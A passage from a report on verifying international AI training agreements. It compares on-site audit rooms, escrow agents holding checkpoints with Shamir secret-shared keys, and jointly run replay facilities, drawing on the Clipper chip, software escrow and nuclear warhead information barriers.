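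Withholding the declared result also takes more care. Neighbouring segments share a checkpoint, so an executor that replays the later one first will already have the declared result of the earlier one. A random draw of 300 segments out of 2,400 would include about 37 such neighbouring pairs. Replaying the segments in chronological order would solve this.

The external links carry too little information to check training, because the chips exchange most of their data over much faster internal networks. Cankaya would either seal off the training cluster as one unit or sample traffic on the internal links. The engineering company Amodo Design is still testing whether simple splitters work at the speeds of these internal links. Without such monitoring, the inspector would depend on the developer's own checkpoints, as in the previous section's procedure.

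The version of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* on the web forum LessWrong drew the objection that training is much harder to repeat exactly than inference. One reply recommends checking inference first and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* speculates about a workaround based on distributed training, in which separate "islands" of computers each train on their own data and only occasionally exchange results. An inspector could then replay the work of one island. With 100 equal islands, this would take a hundredth of the computing needed to replay them all, although the island would still need a copy of the whole model.

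### The case for keeping everything on site

This arrangement requires the fewest copies outside the developer's systems. The developer needs its archive for the inspection anyway, and the extra copies exist only during the replay, in one guarded room. Nobody has to transport a checkpoint or guard the key to an encrypted copy for years.

Leaving the copies with the developer also avoids some legal problems. Baker and colleagues point out that training data could include medical records or classified intelligence, and suggest storing such data in its owner's jurisdiction. An on-site replay can keep it there.

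Developers would probably accept this more readily than handing over files. They would control access to the room, see everything that leaves it and keep their source code on their own premises. In an agreement between two countries, each would be both a developer and an inspector of the other, so each would have a reason to demand only safeguards that it would accept itself.

One disadvantage is that a developer with ten data centres might need ten rooms, each of which could leak. Cankaya lists using fewer, shared rooms as an open question, because the files would then have to travel.

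### Lost, late and refused files

A developer that keeps the files can also withhold them. It gains little by losing a file, because it fails the challenge if it cannot produce the preimage. It also gains little by refusing to hand one over if the agreement treats refusal as a sign of guilt, as Shavit does. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, so that the inspector would not have to prove what the developer was hiding.

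Delay is harder to deal with, because a developer that asks for another week has neither lost the file nor refused to produce it. The commitment prevents it from altering the file during that week, but it could continue a forbidden project. Cankaya's steps include no deadline. A reasonable one could be based on the time needed to move the data. At 100 gigabits per second, the 300 starting states of the largest draw would take 80 hours to transfer, so a week would be generous. After the deadline, the inspector could treat the files as missing.

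The developer supplies the power and cooling, so it could also interrupt the replay and blame a hardware fault. Such faults are common. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites Meta's training of its Llama 3 models, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a 100-hour replay of a single segment on 3,000 chips would have about six interruptions. The paper suggests looking for suspicious failure rates, but with numbers this small, chance alone would produce ten or more interruptions about one time in twelve. The clusters would need to save their progress inside the room and resume after each fault, so that a stoppage delays the inspection by hours instead of ending it.

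Some cases would still need an investigation. Baker and colleagues describe possible steps, in increasing order of severity:

- The inspector asks for clarification, possibly through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control.
- It investigates the suspicious area more intensively, for example by drawing more segments.
- The two sides allow the tests to release more information, or let people examine the developer's declarations, starting with the developer's own employees. At the extreme, the inspector would read the developer's code.
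- The inspector demands that some or all of the developer's AI data centres shut down during the investigation.

They also mention partial penalties, to deter a developer from repeated ambiguous violations. The more intrusive steps would give up the secrecy that justified leaving the files on site. An inspector that wanted the code could try to trigger an investigation by making its own cluster produce a mismatch, so the agreement would have to limit how far an investigation could go on the basis of a mismatch alone.

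### Control of the building

The inspector's cluster would stand in the developer's own building, where the developer could try to open the cabinet, swap a component or tamper with the wiring. Cankaya doesn't expect seals alone to stop a capable state, and wants cameras, sensors and possibly guards from diverse backgrounds to watch the equipment at all times and record who enters and which devices they touch. The two sides would also inspect randomly chosen components. Switching off the cluster wouldn't help the developer, because the inspector would notice that no verdicts were arriving. The developer would have to make the cluster produce believable false verdicts.

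The paper leaves several basic questions about the room open:

- How can each party install its machines securely in a system that all of them share?
- How can the room get electricity securely? Power lines can carry hidden signals.
- Which device should send the data, code and instructions into the room? All the clusters depend on it, because the splitter copies its signal to each of them.
- Where should the inspector's end of the communication link be? One possibility is an outpost near or inside the developer's site.

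The hashes partly address the question about the input device, since a substituted file wouldn't match its commitment. For the code, Cankaya suggests that the instructor could check that both sides have signed a program before running it. But the paper doesn't cover how to build the whole system securely, and an error at that stage could undermine every later inspection.

A LessWrong commenter objected that the design seems to let the developer control how the sampling works, how its work is grouped into hashes and how many faults the two sides tolerate. Using the joint random draw and the fixed hash tree from the previous section would reduce this problem for training segments, but the parties would still have to negotiate the fault limit.

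### A rival's machines next to the weights

To replay a segment, the inspector's cluster needs the full, unencrypted training state, which is probably the hardest condition for a developer to accept. Cankaya proposes isolating the room, letting signals in only through one-way links and checking everything that comes out. He notes that the standard has to be stricter here than in the rest of the data centre, because even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter when a rival's programmable machine is working with weights and training data.

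Deliberate faults show how hard it is to reach that standard. If the agreement tolerates three faults in 300 challenges, the inspector's cluster can leak information through which challenges fail. There are about 4.5 million ways to choose up to three of 300, enough to convey 22 bits, or the answers to 22 yes-or-no questions about the training data. If the inspector learned only the number of faults, from zero to three, the leak would fall to two bits, but the inspector would not know which challenges to investigate.

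Information could also leave through sound, radio waves, power lines or the people who enter the room. Cankaya suggests that the developer require inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another. For the equipment, Baker and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors read their monitoring devices on site under the facility owner's supervision. They also suggest letting a data centre's owner examine a random sample of the devices for unauthorised functions. Such examinations would work better for a simple sensor than for a cluster of AI chips, which Cankaya would treat as untrusted even after an inspection. The inspector also can't take the cluster home with the weights still in its memory, so the design depends on wiping that memory reliably.

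### Precedents for inspecting secrets on the owner's premises

Courts have long needed a way for one company to examine a competitor's source code. The federal court for Northern California publishes a typical model order for patent cases. The owner loads the code onto a secured computer without an internet connection, usually in its lawyers' office, and the other side's approved lawyers and experts go there to read and search it. They may not copy the code onto any device, and the owner may watch to make sure they don't. They can ask for paper copies of limited portions that they need for court documents, and must keep a record of who has seen the code. Reviewers can still remember what they read, so courts also restrict who may enter. These rules rely on a judge who can punish anyone who breaks them, and no court has that power over two rival states.

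An inspector working in a developer's building would need to keep its own records on machines that the developer's staff can't administer. In 2024, OpenAI gave lawyers for *The New York Times* access to its virtual machines so they could search its training data for the newspaper's articles. In November, the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search data on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers had to redo work. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional.

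Some software companies voluntarily let outsiders inspect their source code. Microsoft's Transparency Centers let approved governments examine its products' source code in a controlled facility. The Russian security company Kaspersky opened a similar centre in Zurich in 2018, but the United States still banned sales of its software in 2024, citing the Russian government's potential influence over the company. Inspecting the code could not settle that concern, because the company could change its software later through updates.

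The UK's arrangement with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei is closer to a long-term inspection system. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury opened in 2010 to examine the equipment Huawei supplied for British networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. From 2014, a board led by the government's cybersecurity officials supervised the work. Huawei gave the centre its source code, and the centre reported its findings to Huawei, the network operators and the British authorities. In 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risks, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it examined was the code used to build the software running in the networks. Commitments and replay are meant to solve this problem for AI training by linking the inspected files to the model the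 developer actually built.

*If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* describes arms control inspectors who stayed outside the sites they monitored. For two decades, American inspectors at a Russian missile factory X-rayed every outgoing container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked what left a plant in Utah. This worked because a missile is too big to hide in a small box. A 2 TB copy of a model's weights fits on a finger-sized drive, so guards at the gate of a data centre would need to control much smaller objects and the site's network connections.

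The most recent example is a test of Google's Gemini model in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions that Google was not allowed to see, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from the evaluators. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. It gave Google a confidential report, and neither organization published a safety score. The test relied on hardware attestation, in which a chip produces signed evidence of what software it is running, and the evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the process. Google was also a willing partner. Cankaya's design has to work between governments that suspect each other of cheating and theft, so it can't depend on one side's chips or goodwill.

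## Placing the copies with an escrow agent

An escrow agent is a third party that holds something for two others and releases it only under conditions they have both accepted. In a replay inspection, the developer would send the agent copies of its checkpoints and data shards during the training run. Once the two sides had drawn the segments, the agent would release the matching files to the machines that replay them.

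Commitments already stop the developer from altering files unnoticed. An escrow agent protects the inspector against a developer that refuses to produce a file, keeps asking for more time or blames a failed disk. The copies would also survive if a government left the agreement. But the developer has to accept another copy of its secrets outside its own premises.

Sending the copies is also a burden. In the example run, with a 12 TB training state saved every hour, the developer would have to send about 27 gigabits per second for 100 days. A company trying to keep its weights from leaking would normally block a connection like that. If the two sides drew segments daily and the agent took only the selected ones, the agent would receive an average of three training states a day, which would fit on two 28 TB hard drives that a courier could carry.

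### What the agent can hold

The agent can hold the files themselves, encrypted copies of them, or only part of the key that decrypts them.

| The agent holds | A thief who robs the agent gets | If the developer stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted files | The model and the training data | The agent can still release the files |
| Encrypted files without the key | Data that nobody can read without the key | The files are useless unless someone else has the key |
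| One share of the key | A number that reveals nothing by itself | Enough holders can rebuild the key and decrypt copies stored elsewhere |

An agent that holds unencrypted files can check each one against its commitment on arrival and release it without anyone's help. This suits the inspector best, but the developer then depends on the honesty of the agent's staff, the security of its computers and its government's willingness to leave the files alone.

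Encryption removes most of the dependence on the agent. The developer encrypts each file with a random 256-bit key and sends the agent only the encrypted copy, which the agent could still lose but couldn't read. However, a developer that keeps the only key can refuse to hand it over, so escrow then protects the inspector only against lost files. The encrypted copy also stays sensitive until someone destroys every copy of the key, because a thief could keep a stolen copy for years and wait for the key to leak.

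A storage company could hold the encrypted files while several other organisations each held a share of the key. The developer then couldn't block a release, and no single holder could decrypt the files. A thief would have to steal the files from the storage company and enough shares from the other organisations to decrypt them. The inspector could use a proof of retrievability to check that the company still had the files.

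### How to split a key

Threshold secret sharing divides a secret among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it, while fewer than k learn nothing. Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented such schemes independently in 1979, as *Authentication as a service* (2018) recounts. Shamir's scheme relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. *Mission Impossible* (2021) sets out the steps, which for a 3-of-5 split are:

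1. The developer picks a random parabola q(x) = D + ax + bx², where D is the key.
2. It gives holder 1 the value q(1), holder 2 the value q(2), and so on up to holder 5.
3. Any three holders work out the parabola from their values and calculate q(0), which equals D.

Suppose the key is 7 and the parabola is 7 + 3x + 2x². The five shares are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key with a fixed formula:

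D = 3 × q(1) − 3 × q(2) + q(3) = 36 − 63 + 34 = 7

Holders 1 and 2 can't do this alone. For every possible key, exactly one parabola passes through that key and both of their points, so they can't rule any key out. Real systems replace each number with its remainder after division by a large prime, which makes the shares look random. *Composable Security of Distributed Symmetric Key Establishment Protocol* (2023) includes a proof that the secret is statistically independent of any k − 1 shares, so more computing power would not help a thief who has fewer than k.

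The developer should split the key rather than the files. In Shamir's scheme, each share is as long as the secret, so storage is multiplied by the number of holders, as *How not to share a set of secrets* (2010) points out. Splitting the example's 28.8 PB archive among five holders would take 144 PB, while each share of a 256-bit key takes about 32 bytes.

The scheme protects the key only until the holders combine their shares. The whole key then exists on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can decrypt the file.

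### Theft against loss

A higher threshold makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose. The table assumes that each holder independently has a 5% chance of having its share stolen and a 5% chance of being unavailable when the inspector needs it.

| Split | Thief gets the key | Key unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
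| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

Suppose each share independently has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost. With a 2-of-2 split, a thief needs both shares (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%), but losing either one makes the key unrecoverable (1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%). With a 3-of-5 split, a thief needs at least three shares, and the key becomes unrecoverable only if at least three are lost, so the two risks are equal. Shamir recommended this kind of majority threshold, with n = 2k − 1, where n is the number of shares and k is the number needed to recover the key.

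In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the decryption key for an online election among three trustees and required all three shares to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his share, and the association had to nullify the election, Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association then changed the rule to require only two of the three shares, according to NDTV.

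A developer that fears theft more than loss would probably ask for a 4-of-5 threshold. The inspector would resist, because there would be a 2.3% chance that the key is unavailable and an uncooperative developer could avoid the test. If the developer keeps its own archive, however, a lost escrow key matters only when the developer also refuses to produce the file.

### The Clipper chip

The US government tried a 2-of-2 split in the 1990s. Its Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, encrypted telephone calls but let police with legal authority for a wiretap decrypt them. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, which could unlock every call the chip encrypted. *Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes the system. Smid managed the key escrow programme, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers.

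Officers from two escrow agencies had to be present whenever a technician programmed a batch of chips. Each agency supplied a random seed, and a workstation used both to generate the keys. It then split each key into two numbers that gave the key when combined bit by bit, and each agency kept one on a floppy disk in a safe. The numbers on the disks were encrypted with a key that depended on secrets from both agencies, so neither agency could read even its own number. The Department of Justice (1994) named the agencies as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division.

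When police intercepted an encrypted call on a wiretap, they would ask both agencies for the chip's key. Officers from each agency would bring a disk and load it into a decryption device, which the officers had no authority to use. No individual needed to see a key. This is a useful model for replay, where holders could load their shares into an isolated machine without handling the weights.

Clipper hardly tested these procedures. By September 1994 the agencies had not released a key component for a real wiretap, and by 1996 the chip was defunct. NIST made clear that the standard was voluntary, and many people distrusted the agents. Critics suggested adding a third agent from the private sector or the courts. Other designs, such as one in *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems*, let users choose commercial agents to hold the shares. For replay, the inspector would also need a say in the choice,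 because a developer could choose agents that would take its side.

Clipper also had a technical weakness that is relevant to encrypted checkpoints. With each call, the chip sent a data field containing the information police needed for decryption, and the receiving chip checked the field with a 16-bit checksum. The researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could try about 65,000 false fields until one passed, which would take an estimated 42 minutes. The delay ruled this out for live calls, but it might have worked for e-mail. The agencies would then have been unable to decrypt the messages even though they held the correct key.

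A developer could cheat in a similar way by depositing an encrypted file of random numbers, since the agent can't see inside it. The developer should therefore publish hashes of the original file (with its salt), the encrypted file and the key. The agent can check the hash of the encrypted file on arrival. If the encrypted file is intact and the key is correct, but the decrypted contents don't match the original commitment, the developer is to blame. If the encrypted file no longer matches its hash, the agent has damaged or replaced it. The developer could also hand out inconsistent shares of the key. Verifiable secret sharing, which cryptographers have studied since the 1980s, lets each holder check its share on receipt.

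Escrowed model weights differ from escrowed Clipper keys in the consequences of a leak. A stolen Clipper key would have exposed one device's calls, and only to someone who had also intercepted them, whereas a thief with a checkpoint and its decryption key has the developer's model permanently.

### Holders under one government

Both Clipper agencies belonged to the executive branch, so they answered to the same president. Harris (1994), testifying for the Justice Department, pointed out that the Treasury's unit was separate from the Treasury's law enforcement agencies. That separation would help against a dishonest police officer, but not against an order from the top of the government.

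The 0.12% figure for a 3-of-5 split assumes that the holders fail independently. If three of the five are companies in one country, and there is a 5% chance that its government forces them to hand over their shares, the probability of theft rises to at least 5%, however good the companies' own security is. That is no better than with a single holder. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and American courts can order companies to hand over what they hold.

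An agreement between the United States and China might instead choose two holders from each country and one from a neutral state. No government could then rebuild a key with only its own holders, but one that controlled two shares would need only one of the other three. If each of those three holders had an independent 5% chance of handing over its share, the government would succeed 14.3% of the time. It could also order its two holders to refuse a release, and the key would be unavailable if any of the other three holders was unavailable. If each had an independent 5% chance of being unavailable, that would also happen 14.3% of the time.

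Choosing five holders from five countries would reduce both figures to 1.4%, as long as the countries don't cooperate. Close allies that share intelligence should probably count as one country. Choosing the storage company requires the same care, because a government that controlled it would already have the encrypted files.

### Conditions for releasing a file

An escrow contract has to specify who can obtain a file and when. The Clipper rules, the Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994), are a useful starting point. They list what an agency had to certify before the escrow agents would release a key. The table compares these rules with ones that might suit a replay.

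| Question | Clipper | Possible rule for replay |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | The agency running the wiretap or, in state cases, the chief prosecutor | Named officials of the inspecting body |
| On what evidence? | A certificate of legal authority and its source | The dated Merkle root and the record of the random draw |
| For what? | One chip and one decryption device, by ID number | Only the drawn segments, for one replay site |
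| For how long? | Until the wiretap ends | Until both sides accept the result, with a latest date |
| What if the owner objects? | No procedure | A few days to object, on listed grounds |
| What if an agent fails? | No procedure | Replacements named in advance |

Clipper's agents had to take the evidence largely on trust, because they were to release a key when they received the certificate, and a government lawyer's written confirmation was due only "as soon thereafter as practicable". For replay, the holders could check the evidence themselves by repeating the calculation behind the random draw, and withhold their shares if the requested segments didn't match the result.

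Someone would have to judge a request based on suspicion, such as one prompted by a whistleblower's report, and an ordinary vote may not be enough. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that, in arms control, states have tended not to demand challenge inspections of a country with a powerful patron. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. A random draw would also avoid the need for anyone to make an accusation.

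The contract should limit each release to the files the replay needs, which requires a separate key for each file. Separate keys for the weights and optimizer values would also let the holders release the weights at the end of a segment without the full training state. At three keys per segment, for the weights, optimizer values and data shard, the 2,400 segments in the example would need 7,200 keys. Each holder's shares would take up only about 230 KB.

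The holders should also release the keys gradually. If a replay site needs 100 hours for each segment, it has no use for 300 decrypted checkpoints at once. The holders could release one segment's keys every four days, after receiving signed confirmation that the site had deleted the previous files. Clipper similarly required police to erase a key by the end of the authorised wiretap and send both agencies an authenticated confirmation. The Justice Department had to check this in federal cases but could choose whether to ask in state cases. Defendants couldn't have recordings excluded from a trial on the grounds that police had broken the rules. A replay contract would need a real penalty for violations, such as suspending further releases.

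### Objections and failed agents

Commercial software escrow has a standard procedure for disputed releases. Under a contract between the supplier, the customer and an escrow agent, the supplier deposits its source code with the agent so that the customer can obtain it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. If the customer claims that a release condition has occurred, the agent notifies the supplier, which usually has a week or two to object. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the code until an arbitrator or court decides.

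Software escrow shows that a neutral company can hold valuable secrets under a routine contract. Deposits are sometimes incomplete, so customers can pay the agent to test them, for example by building the program from the deposited files. The equivalent test for a checkpoint would be to replay training from it successfully, but that requires the decrypted file.

Software escrow depends on conditions that a replay inspection between rival states would lack. The supplier wants to keep its customer, and the recipient normally gets the code only to maintain a product it already uses. A court can punish misuse, though contracts usually cap the agent's own liability. Releases are also rare in software escrow, whereas every random draw in a replay inspection would lead to releases.

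If an objection stopped the release until a tribunal decided, the developer would also benefit from delay. The contract could limit objections to a few grounds, such as a request that doesn't match the draw or a security breach at the replay site, and a panel appointed in advance would rule on them within days. If the developer didn't object in time, the holders would release the keys.

An agent might also go bankrupt, suffer a break-in or come under a hostile government's control. If the developer cooperates, it can encrypt the files again and issue shares of the new keys. If it refuses, the holders can refresh the shares of the existing key themselves by adding a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero, which changes every share but not the key. In the earlier example, adding x + x² turns the first three shares from 12, 21 and 34 into 14, 27 and 46. The formula still gives 42 − 81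 + 46 = 7. Combining the old first share with the new second and third gives 36 − 81 + 46 = 1, which is wrong. A thief therefore can't combine one share stolen before the refresh with two stolen after it.

The remaining holders can calculate a share for a replacement holder without rebuilding the key. Refreshing the shares helps only if the holders delete their old ones, and it doesn't help once a thief has collected three shares from the same period.

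### Who could be the agent

The most specific proposal for an international custodian is a draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. *Article IV* would require governments to give the agency model checkpoints on request, including the final model. This would apply to training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps counted to measure a run's size. The treaty would ban larger runs. By a common estimate of six operations per weight per token, the example run would need about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 100 times the limit.

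The agency would use the checkpoints to look for worrying capabilities, not to replay the training, so it would need readable weights rather than just encrypted files. It would also request the files, hold them and judge the results, roles that an escrow contract normally separates. The draft only requires "robust security practices" and leaves the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex. Its writers say they are not policymakers and offer the text as an illustration.

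*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the website's 15-member council with a council of the United States and China, which could later admit others. Each member could veto decisions by the technical body that receives the checkpoints. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from a training site, so on-site examination would be the natural arrangement, but the draft doesn't say where the technical body would keep the checkpoints it requests. The website's version keeps information about declared runs confidential unless the agency finds a violation, while the paper's version would share it with both governments. The paper doesn't specify whether that information includes checkpoints.

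Other proposals give outside parties a smaller role. *OVIG* relies on an audit committee with an odd number of members, but the starting checkpoint and training data are public, so the committee has no secrets to protect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys designs in which a training run can start only if every required party signs it cryptographically. Under this all-of-n rule, any party can block the run. The same rule for escrow releases would let a cheating developer's government block the inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) leaves the agency's powers, voting rules and handling of disputes to future work.

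Arms control treaties give some indication of which kind of body governments might accept as an escrow agent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University, analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the two parties 95% of the time and inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. For a multilateral AI treaty, they recommend a new organisation modelled partly on the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

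These figures show who governments agreed should carry out inspections, so they are not evidence about who held secret files or which arrangements worked best. The paper also warns that a new agency would struggle to recruit. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Holding key shares takes fewer such specialists than running replays, so an agency could start as an escrow agent and leave the replays to others. The historical pattern suggests that in an agreement between only the United States and China, the two governments would rather run the inspections themselves than depend on a third party.

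## Replaying in a jointly run facility, and how the three arrangements compare

In a joint facility, the two sides would run the replay together, away from the developer's premises. The developer would keep its archive and, after the random draw, send encrypted copies of only the drawn segments. Both sides would guard the site while a cluster of AI chips repeated the training, then wipe the machines once they had a verdict. No such facility for AI exists yet. The closest practical experience comes from machines that American nuclear laboratories built to check warheads without revealing how the warheads work.

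### Three proposals for a shared site

Scher and Thiergart call the jointly run facility a "mutually trusted data center", and Baker and colleagues call it a "trusted cluster". Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a "neutral mutually verified data center" in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025).

| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
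|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds and runs it | Not specified | The inspector supplies and operates the machines | Both sides build it, and a third state or an international institution controls it |
| Who guards it | Not specified | The inspector guards the machines, and the developer guards the room around them | Both sides, who must agree before anything enters or leaves |
| What enters | Checkpoints, data, settings and random seed | The developer's declared models, data and code | The developer's files and the inspector's secret tests |
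| What may leave | Short answers to agreed questions | An agreed amount of information, which the developer checks | The results of the agreed tests |
| How ready it is | Partial replay has "medium" feasibility and needs one to five years | Building the clusters is an open problem | Construction could start now, but the security problems have no publicly known robust solution |

In Baker and colleagues' plan, the inspector brings and operates its own chips to guard against false results, and the developer controls the room around them to prevent theft. The developer can block cables and radio waves, watch the operators' screens and search people for storage devices as they leave. Guards might take bribes, but the developer already runs that risk in its own data centres. The plan resembles Cankaya's auditing room, but it uses one cluster instead of three and a site that neither side has to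 host.

Harack and colleagues add a neutral host and also consider the inspector's secrets. An inspector might bring a list of forbidden texts or a test for forged checkpoints, and a developer that learned the details could prepare for them before the next inspection. The facility therefore needs to protect each side's secrets from the other.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that the developer's training records stay encrypted everywhere except in the shared facility. They expect keeping the secrets inside could require new AI hardware or very strict security. They also list such facilities among the projects governments would have to start early.

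### Neither side can prove that the chips are honest

A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers. An examiner can photograph a layer under a microscope, strip it off and photograph the next, but this destroys the chip. Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result for the destroyed chip doesn't show that the chip used for the replay is clean. Watching the factory make the chips might help, but manufacturers guard their methods closely, and their governments treat those methods as a security matter.

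A tampered chip could report a match for a forged segment, or it could store the weights and try to send them out. Letting the inspector supply the machines reduces the risk of a false match, but only if the inspector trusts its own supplier. Honest replays differ more when they run on different types of chip, so a Chinese inspector checking an American developer might need American chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check such chips:

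- The developer converts its program to run on the inspector's own chips as well, so that hidden behaviour in the suspect chips can't move the result far without causing a mismatch.
- The inspector models how the suspect chips should perform and compares this with physical measurements, such as their power use.
- It imitates the chips in software, at roughly 10,000 times the cost. One second of one chip's work would take nearly three hours, so this suits only very small samples.
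- It uses processors and network equipment from its own suppliers for everything except the heavy computing.

Harack and colleagues rely more on confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator and produces signed evidence of which program is running. Each side could review the other's code before it ran, without seeing the other's data. The weakness is that whoever controls the building can open the machines, and Scher and Thiergart point out that Nvidia doesn't design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in similar features of Intel and AMD processors. Harack and colleagues would therefore also monitor the hardware continuously.

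A guarded room protects the developer even if the chips are compromised, because a thief can't use stolen weights until they leave the room. As with the on-site room, the inspector's chips can't leave with data still in them, so the inspector may lose the machines it brought.

### Pass-or-fail machines in nuclear inspections

Warhead inspectors have a similar problem. The gamma rays from a sealed container can show whether it holds a warhead of the declared type, but a detailed measurement also reveals secrets about the design. American laboratories developed information barriers, machines that measure the secret data and display only an agreed result.

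Brookhaven National Laboratory developed one called CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology). It combines a radiation detector with a deliberately simple computer that has no permanent memory for the measurements, so switching off the power erases them. Sandia National Laboratories built TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System), which works by comparison:

1. The two sides agree on a reference item that they both accept as genuine.
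2. The machine measures the item's gamma rays and stores the result as a template, with cryptographic protection against later changes.
3. The machine measures a sealed container and compares the result with the template.
4. The inspector sees only "pass" or "fail".

A template can show only that an item matches the reference item, so the inspector needs some other reason to believe that the reference item was a real warhead. A replay has an advantage because it tests whether the starting checkpoint and data lead to the declared end weights.

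Authentication gives the inspector confidence that such a machine measures accurately, and certification gives the host confidence that it leaks nothing. These goals conflict. To authenticate the machine, the inspector wants to supply it, see its raw measurements and take it home afterwards to examine it. To certify it, the host wants to supply it or examine it at length in private, hide the raw measurements and keep the machine permanently once it has been near a warhead. Whichever side last had the machine to itself could have altered it, so the other side has reason to distrust it.

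Random selection eases this conflict. The two sides produce several copies of the machine, and the inspector chooses at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the machine that processed the secret information, while the inspector examines copies that should be identical to it.

Simple electronics also help. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University described a prototype based on the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple II home computer. It has a few thousand transistors, and its makers had no reason to hide a function in it to deceive future warhead inspectors. Harack and colleagues note that examiners can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features than today's.

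A 1970s processor can't replay the training of a large model, but simple electronics could do some of the work in a joint facility, such as controlling the exit or displaying the verdict. The AI chips would remain hard to trust, so the facility would still depend on cross-checks and guards.

CIVET and TRIS reached the demonstration stage, but no treaty has used them to confirm warheads. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty. But those systems mostly counted nuclear material and missiles or detected test explosions, so their record is weak evidence that rivals could share a computer holding secrets.

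Baker's findings about politics are more useful here. States accepted foreign inspectors near sensitive equipment, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Each of the strongest systems came after a weaker one. The two countries allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, which mattered more to them.

### Where the site stands and who guards it

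Each side would feel safest with the site on its own territory, so Harack and colleagues consider a state that isn't closely aligned with either side one of the best options. The host government could still seize the building. In 2024, Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a politician, although international law protects embassies from such raids. Using several sites in different countries would reduce the damage from a seizure and prevent any one host from gaining leverage by threatening to close its site.

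Legal immunity would protect the site from the host's courts as well as its police. The IAEA has an agreement with Austria that makes its Vienna headquarters inviolable. A replay site would need a similar agreement covering its building, its staff and the drives in transit. Otherwise a local court could order the operators to preserve files they had promised to destroy. In 2025, for example, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, as possible evidence in copyright cases.

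Inside a jointly run facility, neither side's guards should be able to admit a person or release a drive alone. The guards also need to know that nobody has tampered with their cameras. Harack and colleagues point out that if the site has no outside connection, neither government could check the monitoring equipment from home. A site with one permitted outgoing line would be easier to monitor, but both sides would have to control that line.

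Each side might also want the power to wipe or destroy every device that stores data if the site came under attack. A cheating developer could abuse this power because it knows which segments it falsified. If the draw included one, it could wipe the machines during the replay and claim to have detected a break-in. The commitments limit what it would gain, because it would still have to send the same files again. The agreement could also count a second wipe during the same segment as a failed challenge. Destroying the machines would cost more than wiping them. At $30,000 per chip, the price Baker and colleagues give for an Nvidia H100, replacing a cluster of 1,000 chips would cost about $30 million.

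### Choosing the chips at random

The two sides could also take apart a random sample of the AI chips. For a site that needs 1,000 chips, they could buy 1,100, list the serial numbers, and pick 100 to take apart using the same kind of joint random draw they use for segments. If a supplier had tampered with 55 of the 1,100, the sample would include at least one tampered chip more than 99% of the time. If it had tampered with only one, the sample would include that chip about 9% of the time.

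Sampling a tampered chip also helps only if the examiners recognise the change, and Harack and colleagues consider it unclear whether examiners could map a whole advanced chip. They also warn that random inspection can't guard against an attack that needs just one altered device. Sampling therefore works better against a plot that requires many chips, such as falsifying a whole replay, than against one that needs a single chip to store part of the weights.

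### Unlocking the files inside

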